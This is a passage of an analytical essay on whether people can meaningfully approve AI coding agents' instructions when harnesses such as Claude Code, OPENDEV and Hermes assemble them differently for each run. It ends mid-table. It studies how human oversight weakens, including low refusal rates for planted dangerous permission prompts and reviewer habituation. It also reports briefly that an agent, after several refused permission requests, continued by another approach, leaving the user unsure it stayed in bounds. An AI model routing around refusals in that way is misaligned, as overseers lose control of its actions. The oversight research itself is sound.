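# Can Humans Meaningfully Approve AI Agent Instructions That Are Assembled Differently for Each Run?

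## How an agent's instructions are assembled for each run

An AI agent is a large language model that uses tools to work on a task. It reads files, runs commands, looks at the results and picks a next step, often for a long time without a person stepping in. Its behavior depends heavily on its context, all the text the model receives in a run: standing instructions from the vendor (the system prompt), tool descriptions, files of project conventions, notes from earlier sessions, the user's messages, and the output of the commands so far.

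Software almost always assembles an agent's instructions from many separate pieces, and the result varies with the settings, the project, the tools the user has connected and the choices the model makes during the run. An organisation that wants a person to approve the instructions therefore has to work out exactly what that person should read.

The harness is the software that assembles an agent's instructions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the term for the layer around a model that provides its tools and manages its context. Its own harness for programming is Claude Code. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026), which describes an open-source coding agent called OPENDEV, uses the term more narrowly. In that paper, "scaffolding" builds the system prompt and tool list before the first message arrives, and "harness" covers what happens afterwards.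 Instructions enter the context in both phases, so the wider sense is more useful for thinking about approval. A module is a separately written piece of instruction text that may or may not enter the context.

### From a request to a context

Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, an interactive page in the Claude Code documentation, simulates one session and shows the size of each piece of text in tokens (words or fragments of words). In the May 2026 version, a developer opens a project and types "Fix the auth bug where users get 401 after token refresh". That request adds 45 tokens to a context that already holds 7,850. Some of those 7,850 tokens describe skills, which are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task seems to need them.

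| In the context before the request | Tokens | Who or what wrote it |
| :- | -: | :- |
| System prompt | 4,200 | Anthropic |
| Notes from earlier sessions | 680 | The model |
| Working directory, operating system and similar facts | 280 | The harness |
| Names of connected tools | 120 | The tools' developers |
| One-line descriptions of skills | 450 | The skills' authors |
| Personal instruction file | 320 | The developer |
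| Project instruction file | 1,800 | The developer's team |

None of this appears in the developer's terminal, and the request makes up about 0.6% of what the model first receives.

The harness adds more instructions as the work goes on. The model opens a file in `src/api`, and the harness adds 380 tokens of API conventions that someone on the team attached to that folder. When the model opens a test file, the harness adds another 290 tokens on testing. The terminal shows a one-line notice for each addition, without the content. Later the developer asks for a subagent, a second instance of the model with its own context, to research how sessions time out. The subagent gets a shorter system prompt of 900 tokens, its own copy of the project file, and a task description that the first instance wrote. It doesn't get the notes from earlier sessions.

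Text also drops out of the context when it fills up, because Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary. According to Anthropic, it then rereads the main project file from disk, but doesn't reload instructions for particular folders or file types until the model next accesses a matching file. One session can thus run on several different sets of instructions, even if nobody edits a file.

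### What the system prompt contained in April 2026

The largest row in the table, the system prompt, is itself assembled from parts. In April 2026, Claude Code built it from 28 sections. Twenty were included only under certain conditions, and eight appeared in every session. Five of those eight still varied in content. For example, the section on tool use covered only the tools available in that session, and the section on how much to write had one version for Anthropic's staff and another for everyone else. The remaining three had the same wording for every user: ground rules on tools and permissions, guidance on checking with the user before risky or irreversible actions, and a reminder to write down important results before the harness clears them.

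Many of the twenty conditional sections had simple triggers, such as a language preference. Others required several conditions. For example, a snapshot of the project's version history appeared only if the folder was a git repository, the session was not remote, and the user had left git instructions on.

A single setting could also change several sections. Users can write a custom "output style", which describes how they want the agent to respond. Setting one changed the wording of the prompt's opening, added the style's text as a new section and, by default, removed the section on how to approach programming tasks. According to Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code*, the removed text includes guidance on security concerns and on running tests before declaring work complete. A user who only wanted a different tone might well not expect that.

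These details date quickly. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed over 80% of this prompt for its newer models in July 2026. The system prompt was also only part of the agent's instructions. Claude Code had about fifty built-in tools, many with conditions of their own, and in June 2026 Piebald, which publishes the prompt text of each Claude Code release, listed more than 500 separate strings.

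### The assembly procedure

OPENDEV shows the general method in a form that anyone can inspect. Each module is a text file with two labels, an inclusion condition and a priority number. When an agent starts, a component called the PromptComposer goes through four steps, as Bui describes them:

1. It evaluates every module's condition against facts about the session and discards the modules whose condition is false. A module on git workflow, for instance, survives only if the working directory is a git repository.
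2. It sorts the survivors by priority, lowest number first, so that the agent's identity comes before details of its environment.
3. It loads each file and fills in placeholders, such as the current name of the file-editing tool.
4. It joins the pieces into one text.

Let *e* stand for the facts about the session, and let each module *mᵢ* have a condition *cᵢ* and a priority *pᵢ*. The assembled text *T(e)* is the concatenation, in ascending order of *pᵢ*, of every *mᵢ* for which *cᵢ(e)* is true. A configuration is a complete set of true or false values for the conditions. Two developers with identical copies of OPENDEV get different texts if one works inside a repository with an OpenAI model and the other works outside one with an Anthropic model. The first gets the git and OpenAI modules, and the second gets the Anthropic module in place of both.

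If a module's file is missing, the composer skips it and the agent starts with a reduced prompt. Bui designed it this way so that a partly broken installation would still work, which is reasonable for a programming tool. But it also means that the agent can run without an approved safety module.

OPENDEV then merges six sources before each call to the model: the system prompt, project and user rules, files the user has referenced, the conversation history, reminders, and the current request. The reminders are short instructions that the harness inserts when one of eight detectors fires, for example when the agent is about to finish with items left on its to-do list. Bui added them because instructions at the top of the context lost their influence in sessions of more than about 15 tool calls.

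### What decides whether a module enters

OPENDEV's start-up conditions are all facts that a program can look up. Four other kinds of conditions are much harder to settle in advance.

Settings that code reads are the easiest to check. Claude Code's instructions for committing changes, the step that records them in the project's history, can include an order to run a skill named `verify` or `simplify` right before each commit. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, the order appears if, when the session starts, the skill comes from a location such as a project or personal folder rather than being bundled with the product, the model has permission to invoke it, and nobody has switched off the built-in git instructions. A reviewer who has the settings and folders could work out before the run whether the order will appear.

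The second kind of condition is a file path. Anthropic gives the example of a rule for `src/api/**`, meaning everything under that folder, which requires all API handlers to validate their input with a software library called Zod. The rule loads once the model reads or edits a matching file, so whether it is included depends on which files the model works with during the task. According to Anthropic's documentation, if the header that holds the path has a syntax error, Claude Code ignores the header and loads the rule as if it had no path restriction.

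The instructions an agent receives can also depend on whether a particular file exists. By default, Claude Code reads a project's `AGENTS.md`, an instruction file that many coding agents share, only if it finds no `CLAUDE.md` or `CLAUDE.local.md` in the working directory or above it. If a developer on a team that relies on `AGENTS.md` creates a private `CLAUDE.local.md` for a few personal preferences, Claude Code stops loading the team's instructions on that developer's machine, without warning.

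With skills, the model itself can choose which instructions to load. The harness puts only a skill's name and description in the context, and adds the full text if the model invokes the skill or the user calls it by name. Anthropic's tutorial builds a skill called `summarize-changes`, whose description recommends it for answering questions about what has changed, drafting a commit message and reviewing a diff (a line-by-line list of changes). It is unclear whether a request like "is this ready to ship?" would trigger it. *Context Engineering for Coding Agents* (2026), a primer from the consultancy Thoughtworks, notes that it is never certain that the model will load a skill when a person would expect it to. A skill's author can remove that uncertainty by reserving the skill for users, but then the model can't load it on its own. Even then, the text can vary between runs, because `summarize-changes`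 contains a command that is replaced by its output, the current list of changes, before the model sees the text.

The fourth kind concerns text from outside the reviewed files. Agents connect to external tool servers through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard, and Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) gives each server an optional field for natural-language guidance to the model. Anthropic's documentation server uses this field to send guidance that includes "Prefer information returned by this server over prior knowledge". The inclusion condition is simply that the user has connected a server that sends instructions and that the harness uses them. The server's operator chooses the text and can change it later.

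A server may assemble its text from modules. A developer writing on the Model Context Protocol blog (2025) describes code for GitHub's tool server that always sends advice on handling large responses, but adds a sentence describing a three-step code review workflow only if the user has enabled the relevant tools. In a small trial, GPT-5-Mini followed the workflow in 8 of 10 sessions with the extra sentence and 2 of 10 without it. Claude Sonnet 4 followed it in 9 of 10 sessions with the sentence and 10 of 10 without. Ten sessions per condition is thin evidence, and both models are now old, but the gap for GPT-5-Mini is large for one conditional sentence.

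An agent's instructions can also include memory that no person wrote. Claude Code's auto memory consists of notes that the model writes for its own later use. It is on by default in local sessions, and each session starts by loading the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the memory's index file, whichever comes first. Users can open and edit the notes but are not required to. OPENDEV ranks stored lessons by a weighted score (0.5 for how helpful the lesson has proved, 0.3 for recency and 0.2 for similarity to the current request) and puts the top ones in the system prompt. Rewording a request can therefore change which lessons the system prompt includes.

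### Why developers assemble text this way

Although one fixed prompt would be far easier to review, Bui argues against it because irrelevant sections use up limited context space and dilute the sections that matter. Anthropic also recommends keeping each project instruction file under 200 lines, because the model follows longer files less reliably, and moving anything that concerns only part of a project into path rules or skills. A long reference document in a skill takes up almost no context until the model uses it.

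The other reason is cost, because the harness resends the system prompt with every call to the model and the customer pays for each token. Some providers cache their processing of the start of a prompt and charge much less for that part when the next call begins with exactly the same text. Bui estimates that 80 to 90% of OPENDEV's system prompt is stable enough to cache, and that caching cuts the cost of that part by about 88%. By those estimates, resending the whole prompt costs roughly a quarter of what it would without caching.

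Caching also influences the order of the text. Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, assembles its prompt in three tiers, ordered from stable to volatile. Nous Research's *Prompt Assembly* explains that shared project files come before any line naming the current working copy, so that parallel sessions on one project share a longer opening. The order of the finished prompt therefore does not necessarily reflect importance. The prompt can also differ from the files on disk. If Hermes saves a new memory mid-session, the file changes at once, but the prompt keeps the old version until the harness next rebuilds it.

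### What a reviewer reads and what the agent runs on

Where humans review an agent's instructions, they review individual files. Anthropic advises teams to give their project instruction file an owner and to review changes to it like code. *Build once, run on any agent* (Griffiths, 2026) presents skills as files that teams can review and reuse, while tools and permissions stay specific to each host product. Reviewing files is sensible, but the model receives each file together with any other modules whose conditions were met. Some of those modules may contradict the file, and the reviewer may never have seen them combined.

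Nous Research has met a version of the problem in its own code reviews, because a one-line change to the Hermes code can rewrite the prompt without the diff showing it. The developers therefore run the real assembly code for nine standard set-ups, such as a terminal session, a Telegram chat and a scheduled job, and store the finished prompts next to the code. Reviewers read the actual prompt text, and the core team must approve any change to it.

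All nine prompts come from a fresh installation with default settings. Once a user adds a project file, installs a skill or lets the agent save a memory, the agent runs on a prompt that is not among the nine. It is an open question whether the core team has meaningfully approved that prompt.

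## What makes an approval meaningful, and what reviewers can understand

A person can sign off on a set of instructions without the signature meaning much. The reviewer may have skimmed the text, had no real option to say no, or read a version that the agent never ran on. An approval is meaningful to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. The reviewer understands the instructions well enough to predict their important effects.
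2. The reviewer has the authority and the time to refuse.
3. The approval covers the text that the agent will run on.

A reviewer should be able to predict the important effects of an agent's instructions, such as whether the agent will run the tests before declaring its work complete or ask before it deletes files. This is a fairly modest standard, since it doesn't require predicting every sentence the model will write, which nobody can do even from a short fixed prompt. A fair test compares what a reviewer can predict from assembled instructions with what the same person could have predicted from one fixed prompt.

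A reviewer can approve a family of texts without reading every one, if the reviewer knows what the texts have in common and that is enough to predict the effects that matter. Nous Research's core team reviews the nine standard prompts. Its approval covers the right text, and the team has the power to refuse, but it is less clear how well the team can predict the agent's behavior. The approval extends to a changed prompt only if the new text belongs to a family that the team understood.

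### Legal standards for human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is a useful legal reference for the first two conditions. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

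No provider has to comply with Article 14 yet. The obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them when it entered into force six days earlier. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples. For AI in products covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028.

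An ordinary coding agent is unlikely to count as high-risk. Article 14 also concerns people who oversee a system while it operates, and it doesn't require anyone to approve instructions beforehand. It is therefore more a source of criteria than a rule that settles the matter, and it helps little with the third condition, that the approved text is the one that runs.

Data protection law comes a little closer. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation can't escape this restriction by having an employee click "confirm" on each decision. The human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A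 reviewer who has read only some of the modules in an agent's context would struggle to meet that last requirement. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 uses the phrase "meaningful human involvement" but leaves it largely undefined. Anyone deciding whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics.

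Some critics think people can't do what such rules require. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight functions the policies assign to them. Green argues that the policies then do harm, because they create a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies avoid accountability for faulty systems. Green proposes requiring agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it. In *the human in the loop illusion*, the security newsletter Resilient Cyber makes a similar complaint about having people approve AI agents' actions.

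This is a strong criticism of untested oversight, but it doesn't establish that people fail at every kind of review. Green's remedy suggests looking at what reviewers can do on a particular task. When instructions vary from run to run, that task is to understand many versions of a text at once.

### Finding a fault and finding where it occurs

Research on configurable software includes a close analogue. In 2016 Jean Melo, Claus Brabrand and Andrzej Wąsowski published a controlled experiment on how optional features affect debugging. A feature here is a switch that includes or omits certain lines of a program, much as an inclusion condition includes or omits a module.

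*Real Bugs Real Projects Real Impact*, a set of lecture slides by Wąsowski, describes the experiment's design. The 69 participants (31 master's students, 32 doctoral students and 6 postdoctoral researchers) looked for bugs in three programs based on the Linux kernel, BusyBox (a collection of Unix tools) and a commercial racing game. Each program had 25 to 35 lines and fitted on one screen. The researchers made three versions of each, with the same bug but zero, one or three optional features. Each participant worked under every condition (a cross-over design), so that differences in skill would not distort the comparison.

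The average time to find a bug rose linearly with the number of features, and the spread between fast and slow participants grew. Most participants identified the bug even with three features, but many could not correctly name the configurations where it occurred. Some listed too few and others too many, and precision fell as the number of features increased.

The BusyBox program illustrates the difficulty. In *Variability through the Eyes of the Programmer*, Melo, Narcizo and colleagues explain a version with three optional features, LFS, AUTH and CGI. One passage gives a variable its value, but the program contains that passage only if LFS is on. A later line, reached only if AUTH or CGI is on, reads the variable, and the program fails if the variable has no value by then.

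| | LFS on | LFS off |
| :- | :- | :- |
| AUTH and CGI both off | Works | Works |
| Only AUTH on | Works | Fails |
| Only CGI on | Works | Fails |
| AUTH and CGI both on | Works | Fails |

Three of the eight configurations contain the fault. To list them, a reader has to combine conditions from different parts of the program, including the absence of some code. People seem to find absence hard to keep in mind. Wąsowski and colleagues collected 98 real configuration-dependent bugs, half of which occurred only when at least one feature was switched off. Wąsowski suggests that programmers forget to mentally disable features as they read. A Linux kernel developer told the researchers that it is hard to think about more than five features at a time.

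Reviewers of agent instructions can make the same mistake. Someone who has read all of Claude Code's modules, including its guidance on security and testing, could easily forget that a custom output style removes that guidance by default.

In a smaller follow-up, Melo and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 20 programmers, again mostly students and researchers. Three features doubled the average debugging time, from roughly five minutes to ten. Participants also spent longer on ordinary lines close to optional ones. In one program, the time spent on such a passage rose from 25 to 43 seconds, although the passage was the same in every configuration. Some participants considered one configuration at a time, while others tried to consider them all at once, and one reported "compiling every combination in mind".

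### How far the result carries over to prose

Both experiments used small Java programs with at most three features, and no participants read prose instructions. The finding about naming configurations probably applies best to prose, because working out which configurations contain both module A and module B depends on the inclusion conditions and is equally hard whether the modules contain code or English. This gets harder as the number of conditions grows, and Claude Code's system prompt had twenty conditional sections in April 2026.

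The encouraging finding that most people found the bug is a weaker guide to reviewing agent instructions, because Java has exact rules. A participant who suspects a crash can trace the program line by line to check. But suppose one module requires an agent to keep its messages short and another requires it to explain every risky step. No rule of English determines which takes priority, and the model may resolve the conflict differently from one run to the next. A reviewer can therefore be unsure what the instructions will do even when there is only one configuration and they know exactly what it contains.

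Prose may also be easier to review than code. Melo and colleagues cite earlier eye-tracking research in which readers' eyes rested longer on source code than on natural-language text. A model may also handle a small contradiction sensibly where a program would crash, so some conflicts that a reviewer misses will do no damage. The exact times from these experiments are therefore a poor guide to how long instruction review takes. The order of difficulty is more likely to be the same, and reviewers can probably notice a bad instruction more easily than they can list the runs it will affect.

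### What tools can add

Tools can do some of this work for reviewers. Meinicke, Wong and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Differences among Executions with Variational Traces*, built a tool that runs a program in all its configurations together and records where they diverge. It executes shared steps only once. When an option changes a value or the path through the program, the tool splits the record and labels each branch with the settings that lead to it. In one example, a variable stays empty unless `flag` is on, and a later step fails on an empty variable if `ipv4` is on. The record shows that the failure occurs when `flag` is off and `ipv4` is on.

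The researchers tested the tool, Varviz, on ten people at Carnegie Mellon University, eight of them undergraduates. Five used Varviz and five used the standard debugger of a popular programming environment, with a limit of 30 minutes per task. One task involved a simulated elevator with six options and 20 valid configurations. The other involved a program that could read one file but failed on a slightly different one.

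| Task | With Varviz | With the standard debugger |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Elevator: average time | 12 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Elevator: correct solutions | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| File reader: average time | 9 minutes | 27 minutes |
| File reader: correct solutions | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Ten people is a small sample, and the researchers were testing their own tool, but the gap between the groups is very large. On the elevator task, the Varviz users identified the failing condition almost at once because the trace displays it. Many participants in the 2016 experiment had failed at a similar step. The debugger group had to change the options and rerun the program by hand. Meinicke and colleagues acknowledge that a simple tool listing the failing configurations would have helped the debugger group, though it would not have explained the cause.

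Another limit of such tools is that their output can be too long for a person to review. The researchers also ran theirs on Checkstyle, a program with 141 options and more than 2¹³⁵ configurations. The analysis took about three and a half minutes, but the complete trace contained 290,477 statements. Restricting the trace to a single option cut it to about 2,000 statements on average. A reviewer can get good answers to particular questions this way without understanding the whole program.

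For agent instructions, a similar tool could label every module with the conditions under which it appears and show which modules can appear together. That would help a lot with the task people do worst. The tool could not trace how the assembled text affects the model's behavior in the same way, because the model doesn't execute sentences according to fixed rules.

### The caching bug of March 2026

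Professional reviewers with good tools can also miss a fault that appears only under certain conditions. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case in Claude Code's context-management code. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in context so that the reasons for past edits remain available on later turns. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic shipped a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour, to make resuming faster and cheaper. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Users complained that Claude had become forgetful and repetitive, and Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

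The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug arose from the interaction between the harness's context management, the interface to the model and the model's extended reasoning, and it affected only stale sessions. After the complaints, Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One changed how the product displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions.

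This fault was in code, not in an instruction, but it matters for approving instructions because the code determined what the model received. (The same report covers an instruction fault from April, a length limit that hurt coding quality.) A person could have read and understood every instruction module, and the agent would still have worked from a context that nobody intended.

Anthropic later ran its AI code reviewer on the changes that had introduced the bug. The reviewer found the bug when it used Claude Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code repositories, but not when it used Opus 4.6. This was a single bug that Anthropic already knew about, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raised. Newer models would probably do better. The more lasting lesson may be that reviewers need access to related code, since Anthropic responded by letting its reviewer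 draw on additional repositories. Human reviewers who see only the changed lines are at a similar disadvantage.

An AI reviewer can make a human approval more meaningful by pointing to a problem that the person can then check. If the person accepts the AI's finding of no problems without checking it, the AI has done the review and the human approval adds little.

### How often people say yes

Reviewers also need to be willing and able to refuse. The best recent figures come from permission prompts, where the harness pauses to ask the user to approve an action such as running a command. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

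A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people have stopped paying attention. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them, and Anthropic thinks most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rate also excludes actions that users are no longer asked to approve. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allows certain shell commands without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

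A better test is to plant requests that a careful reviewer should refuse. Anthropic commissioned a study with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

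These numbers are far more informative than the 97%, though they have weaknesses. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting real data might be more careful. Anthropic also published the study to support a product change: since August 14, new sessions on several of its plans have run by default in "auto mode", where an automated classifier makes most of these decisions. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Even so, the true rate for human reviewers would have to be far higher than 13.6% for their approval to be an adequate safeguard.

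Code review more closely resembles how teams approve instruction files, and attention seems to decline there too. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents. Approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of GitHub Copilot's changes and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of changes by Devin, another coding agent. Better code from the agents could explain part of the rise, but the researchers favor habituation, based on their analysis of how much effort reviewers put into comments. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

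Some approvals fail because the approval prompt leaves out what matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with users' files, and user review was a contributing factor in 105. Users let actions through automatically in 80 of those, and the prompt was uninformative in 31. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Approving a skill from its name and one-line description has the same weakness.

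People object much more often when they review something larger. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. A rejected plan may only mean that the user wanted something different, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the rejections caught real problems. The response options may also matter. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that Devin lets users attach comments or changes when they review a plan, which makes it easier to object than a yes-or-no choice does. Still, the difference is a hopeful sign for instruction review, because people read an instruction file, like a plan, as prose before the work begins, and they don't have to approve a new one every few minutes.

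A refusal must also have an effect. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several permission requests, and the agent then continued with a different approach. The practitioner could not tell whether it was still staying within the intended boundary. Similarly, a team might reject an instruction module, but the agent could still receive the same advice from a connected tool server or from notes it wrote in an earlier session.

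## How many configurations there are, and which can be listed

A reviewer could avoid guessing by reading every text the harness might assemble, but only if someone can list the texts and there are few enough to read. Claude Code's system prompt of April 2026 is a convenient test case because its optional sections had explicit conditions.

### A worked example with ten settings

Suppose ten yes/no settings control the prompt's optional sections. (The real prompt depended on more.) These ten settings have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, but many produce identical text because some settings matter only when others are on.

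Four of the settings concern subagents. The agent tool lets the model start them, and without it the harness leaves out all instructions about subagents. Exploration agents search a codebase, and the verification agent checks complex work before the main agent reports that it has finished. Each has its own section. In fork mode, a new subagent branches off from the main agent and runs in the background. Turning on this mode rewords the general section on subagents and removes the exploration section.

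This part of the prompt has only one possible text when the agent tool is off. When the agent tool and fork mode are both on, it has two, with or without the verification section. When the agent tool is on and fork mode is off, it has four more, because the exploration and verification sections can each be present or absent. Skill search requires skills to be on, so those two settings give three texts. The other four settings work independently.

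| Settings | Combinations | Distinct texts |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Agent tool, exploration agents, fork mode, verification agent | 16 | 7 |
| Skills, skill search | 4 | 3 |
| Memory, non-interactive session, ask-user tool, git repository | 16 | 16 |
| All ten | 1,024 | 336 |

The total is 7 × 3 × 16 = 336 assembled texts. At ten minutes each, a reviewer could read them all in 56 hours. Twenty more independent on/off settings would multiply the total by 2²⁰, to about 352 million texts, which would take about 6,700 years to read at the same pace. Twenty is a plausible number, since Claude Code's fifty or so built-in tools also had conditions.

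The gap between 1,024 and 336 can mislead people who check settings instead of text. If the agent tool is off, the prompt contains no instruction for the agent to get its work checked, even when the verification agent is switched on. An administrator who switched it on might reasonably believe the instruction is there.

*How Configurable is Linux?* (Kuiter, Sundermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the numbers of options, valid configurations, program variants and distinct program variants. The number of distinct texts matters most for reading, because nobody needs to read the same text twice. But a reviewer also needs the settings to know which of the texts will run.

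### Counting without listing

Engineers describe large families of products with feature models, which are formal lists of options and the constraints among them. *Variability Modeling in the Real*, a study of the models for the Linux kernel and the embedded operating system eCos, describes the usual elements: optional features, groups from which the user must choose exactly one feature, and further constraints that connect features in different parts of the model. Linux has more than 15,000 interdependent options, according to *Linux Kernel Configurations at Scale* (2025).

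The worked example fits into one line of logic. Let *a* mean that the prompt has a section on subagents, *f* that this section has its fork wording, *x* that the exploration section appears, *v* that the verification section appears, *s* that the section on skills appears, and *k* that the one on skill search does. The constraints are:

(*f* → *a*) ∧ (*x* → *a*) ∧ (*v* → *a*) ∧ ¬(*f* ∧ *x*) ∧ (*k* → *s*)

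The arrow means "requires", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Each assignment of true and false that satisfies the formula, combined with a choice for each of the four independent settings, is one valid configuration. Computer scientists call counting such assignments "model counting", where a "model" is a satisfying assignment, not an AI model.

Kübler, Zengler and Küchlin (2010), in *Model Counting in Product Configuration*, explain how a solver can do this without visiting every case. Applied to the example, the method goes as follows:

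1. The solver looks for groups of variables that share no constraints. Here *a*, *f*, *x* and *v* form one group, *s* and *k* form another, and the four independent settings stand alone.
2. It counts each group separately. If *a* is false, then *f*, *x* and *v* must be false too, which leaves one solution. If *a* is true, *f* and *x* can take any values except both true, which leaves three possibilities, and *v* is free, which doubles them to six. The group has seven solutions, and the same reasoning gives three for *s* and *k*.
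3. Once nothing constrains the remaining variables, it counts a factor of two for each and stops searching. The four independent settings contribute 2⁴ = 16.
4. It multiplies the results.

Twenty more independent settings would therefore add almost no work for the solver, although they would add thousands of years for the reader.

Kübler and colleagues tried their solver on the ordering rules for the Mercedes-Benz E-Class, a car with about 1,500 configuration options. The set-up closely resembles prompt assembly. Mercedes-Benz keeps one master parts list for the whole model line, each part has a selection condition, and an order includes every part whose condition is true. For three body styles, the solver counted 5.9 × 10¹⁰, 9.4 × 10⁶⁰ and 9.9 × 10¹⁰³ valid orders. Computing the largest count took a little over two hours on a desktop computer of the time.

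An early version of the rules for the first body style allowed 2.9 × 10³⁴ orders, about 10²³ times as many as the production version. The researchers attribute the drop to better and more detailed documentation. A very large count can therefore partly reflect constraints that nobody has written down. This could easily happen with agents. If two sections never appear together but no document records this, an analyst will count combinations that can't occur.

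A solver can also count the configurations that contain a particular option. In the worked example, the exploration section appears in 96 of the 336 texts, and it appears alongside the verification section in 48. If a reviewer found that those two sections conflicted, they would know that 48 texts had the problem. Many participants in Wąsowski's debugging experiment found this task hard, but a solver does it exactly. The count doesn't measure how often the problem would arise in practice. Kübler and colleagues point out that an option could be allowed in 90% of valid configurations while customers choose it in only 10% of orders.

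### Does a huge number mean a huge task?

The hundreds of millions of possible texts would matter much less if their sections didn't affect one another. A reviewer could then read each section once, which for thirty settings would mean a few dozen sections. The effort would grow with the number of sections instead of the number of combinations.

Conventional software often comes close to this. In *Variational Debugging*, Meinicke (2019) ran eight configurable programs in all their configurations at once, using the method behind the Varviz tool, and recorded every point where options jointly affected the data or the path of execution. Two of the thesis's small test programs show how widely the number of distinct results can vary. With ten options that each add 1 to a total, the 1,024 configurations produce only 11 different totals, whereas options that add 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on give every configuration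 a different total.

Real programs were mostly closer to the easy end. Many options never interacted, and the effects of others stayed local. In seven of the eight programs, covering all configurations took no more than about four times as many instructions as an average run of a single configuration. For Checkstyle, which has more than 2¹³⁵ configurations, the factor was about two. The exception was QuEval, a program for comparing database index structures, with a factor of nearly 100. Its options select among alternative structures that share little work.

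Meinicke also found that many options occasionally interact at once, a pattern the thesis calls "rare high interaction degrees". At one point in Checkstyle, 40 options interacted. Testers who rely on covering arrays, which are small samples that include every combination of any two or three settings, can miss a fault that needs many settings at once. Most of the interactions Meinicke found were probably harmless, because the thesis counted any joint effect on a run as an interaction. It also used only one input per program, and other inputs could have exposed more interactions.

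How well this carries over to agents is uncertain. In a program, an option that touches only its own data doesn't affect the rest of the program. A language model processes all the modules in its context together, so a sentence about commit messages could affect how the agent handles tests. Meinicke's result is a good reason not to treat the raw count as a measure of difficulty, but it doesn't establish that instructions are mostly independent.

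### What 49 captured sessions can show

There would also be less cause for concern if most possible configurations never occurred. *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026), a study mainly of contradictions in system prompts, recorded what Claude Code sent to the model in 49 sessions between March 3 and 7, 2026. Within a version of Claude Code, only the environment section varied, with details such as the working directory, git status and date. The instructions on behavior, safety, tools, memory and format changed only between versions.

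This seems inconsistent with a prompt that had twenty conditional sections a month later. The likely explanation is that people rarely change their settings. A developer who never changes the output style or skill settings will get nearly the same system prompt every day, however many others are possible.

The sample is too small to support much more than that. Mason doesn't report how many people the sessions came from or which settings they covered. If all 49 came from one machine, they show only that one person's set-up was stable for five days. Even if they were a random sample of all Claude Code sessions, finding no exceptions in 49 would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with exceptions in up to about 6% of sessions. Those would probably include sessions with unusual configurations, which a reviewer has particular reason to worry about. The finding also covers only the system prompt.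 Path rules, skills and other text that enters later could have differed in every session.

An organisation can start by recording and reviewing the configurations its staff actually run. The list will probably be short, and it will stay accurate until somebody changes a setting or the vendor ships an update.

### Conditions that the model decides

Everything so far assumes that each inclusion condition has a definite answer. But the model may include a skill in one run and leave it out of another that starts from identical facts, so a skill's condition has only a probability of being met.

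The harness also influences which skills the model chooses. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that the harness determines which folders to scan for skills, how to present their descriptions and how many descriptions fit in the context. *Cortex* (2026) explains that in Claude Code, some descriptions appear only after the agent has read or written a matching file. The model can't choose those skills until its work leads it to such a file.

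The most extensive measurements come from *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents 87 tasks, each with a small set of relevant skills that experts had selected. The task instructions never mentioned the skills. Each pairing of model and harness attempted every task three times, making 261 runs per pairing, and the researchers checked whether the agent had opened any of the skills supplied.

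| Model | Harness | Runs in which the agent opened a relevant skill |
| :- | :- | -: |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 99.2% |
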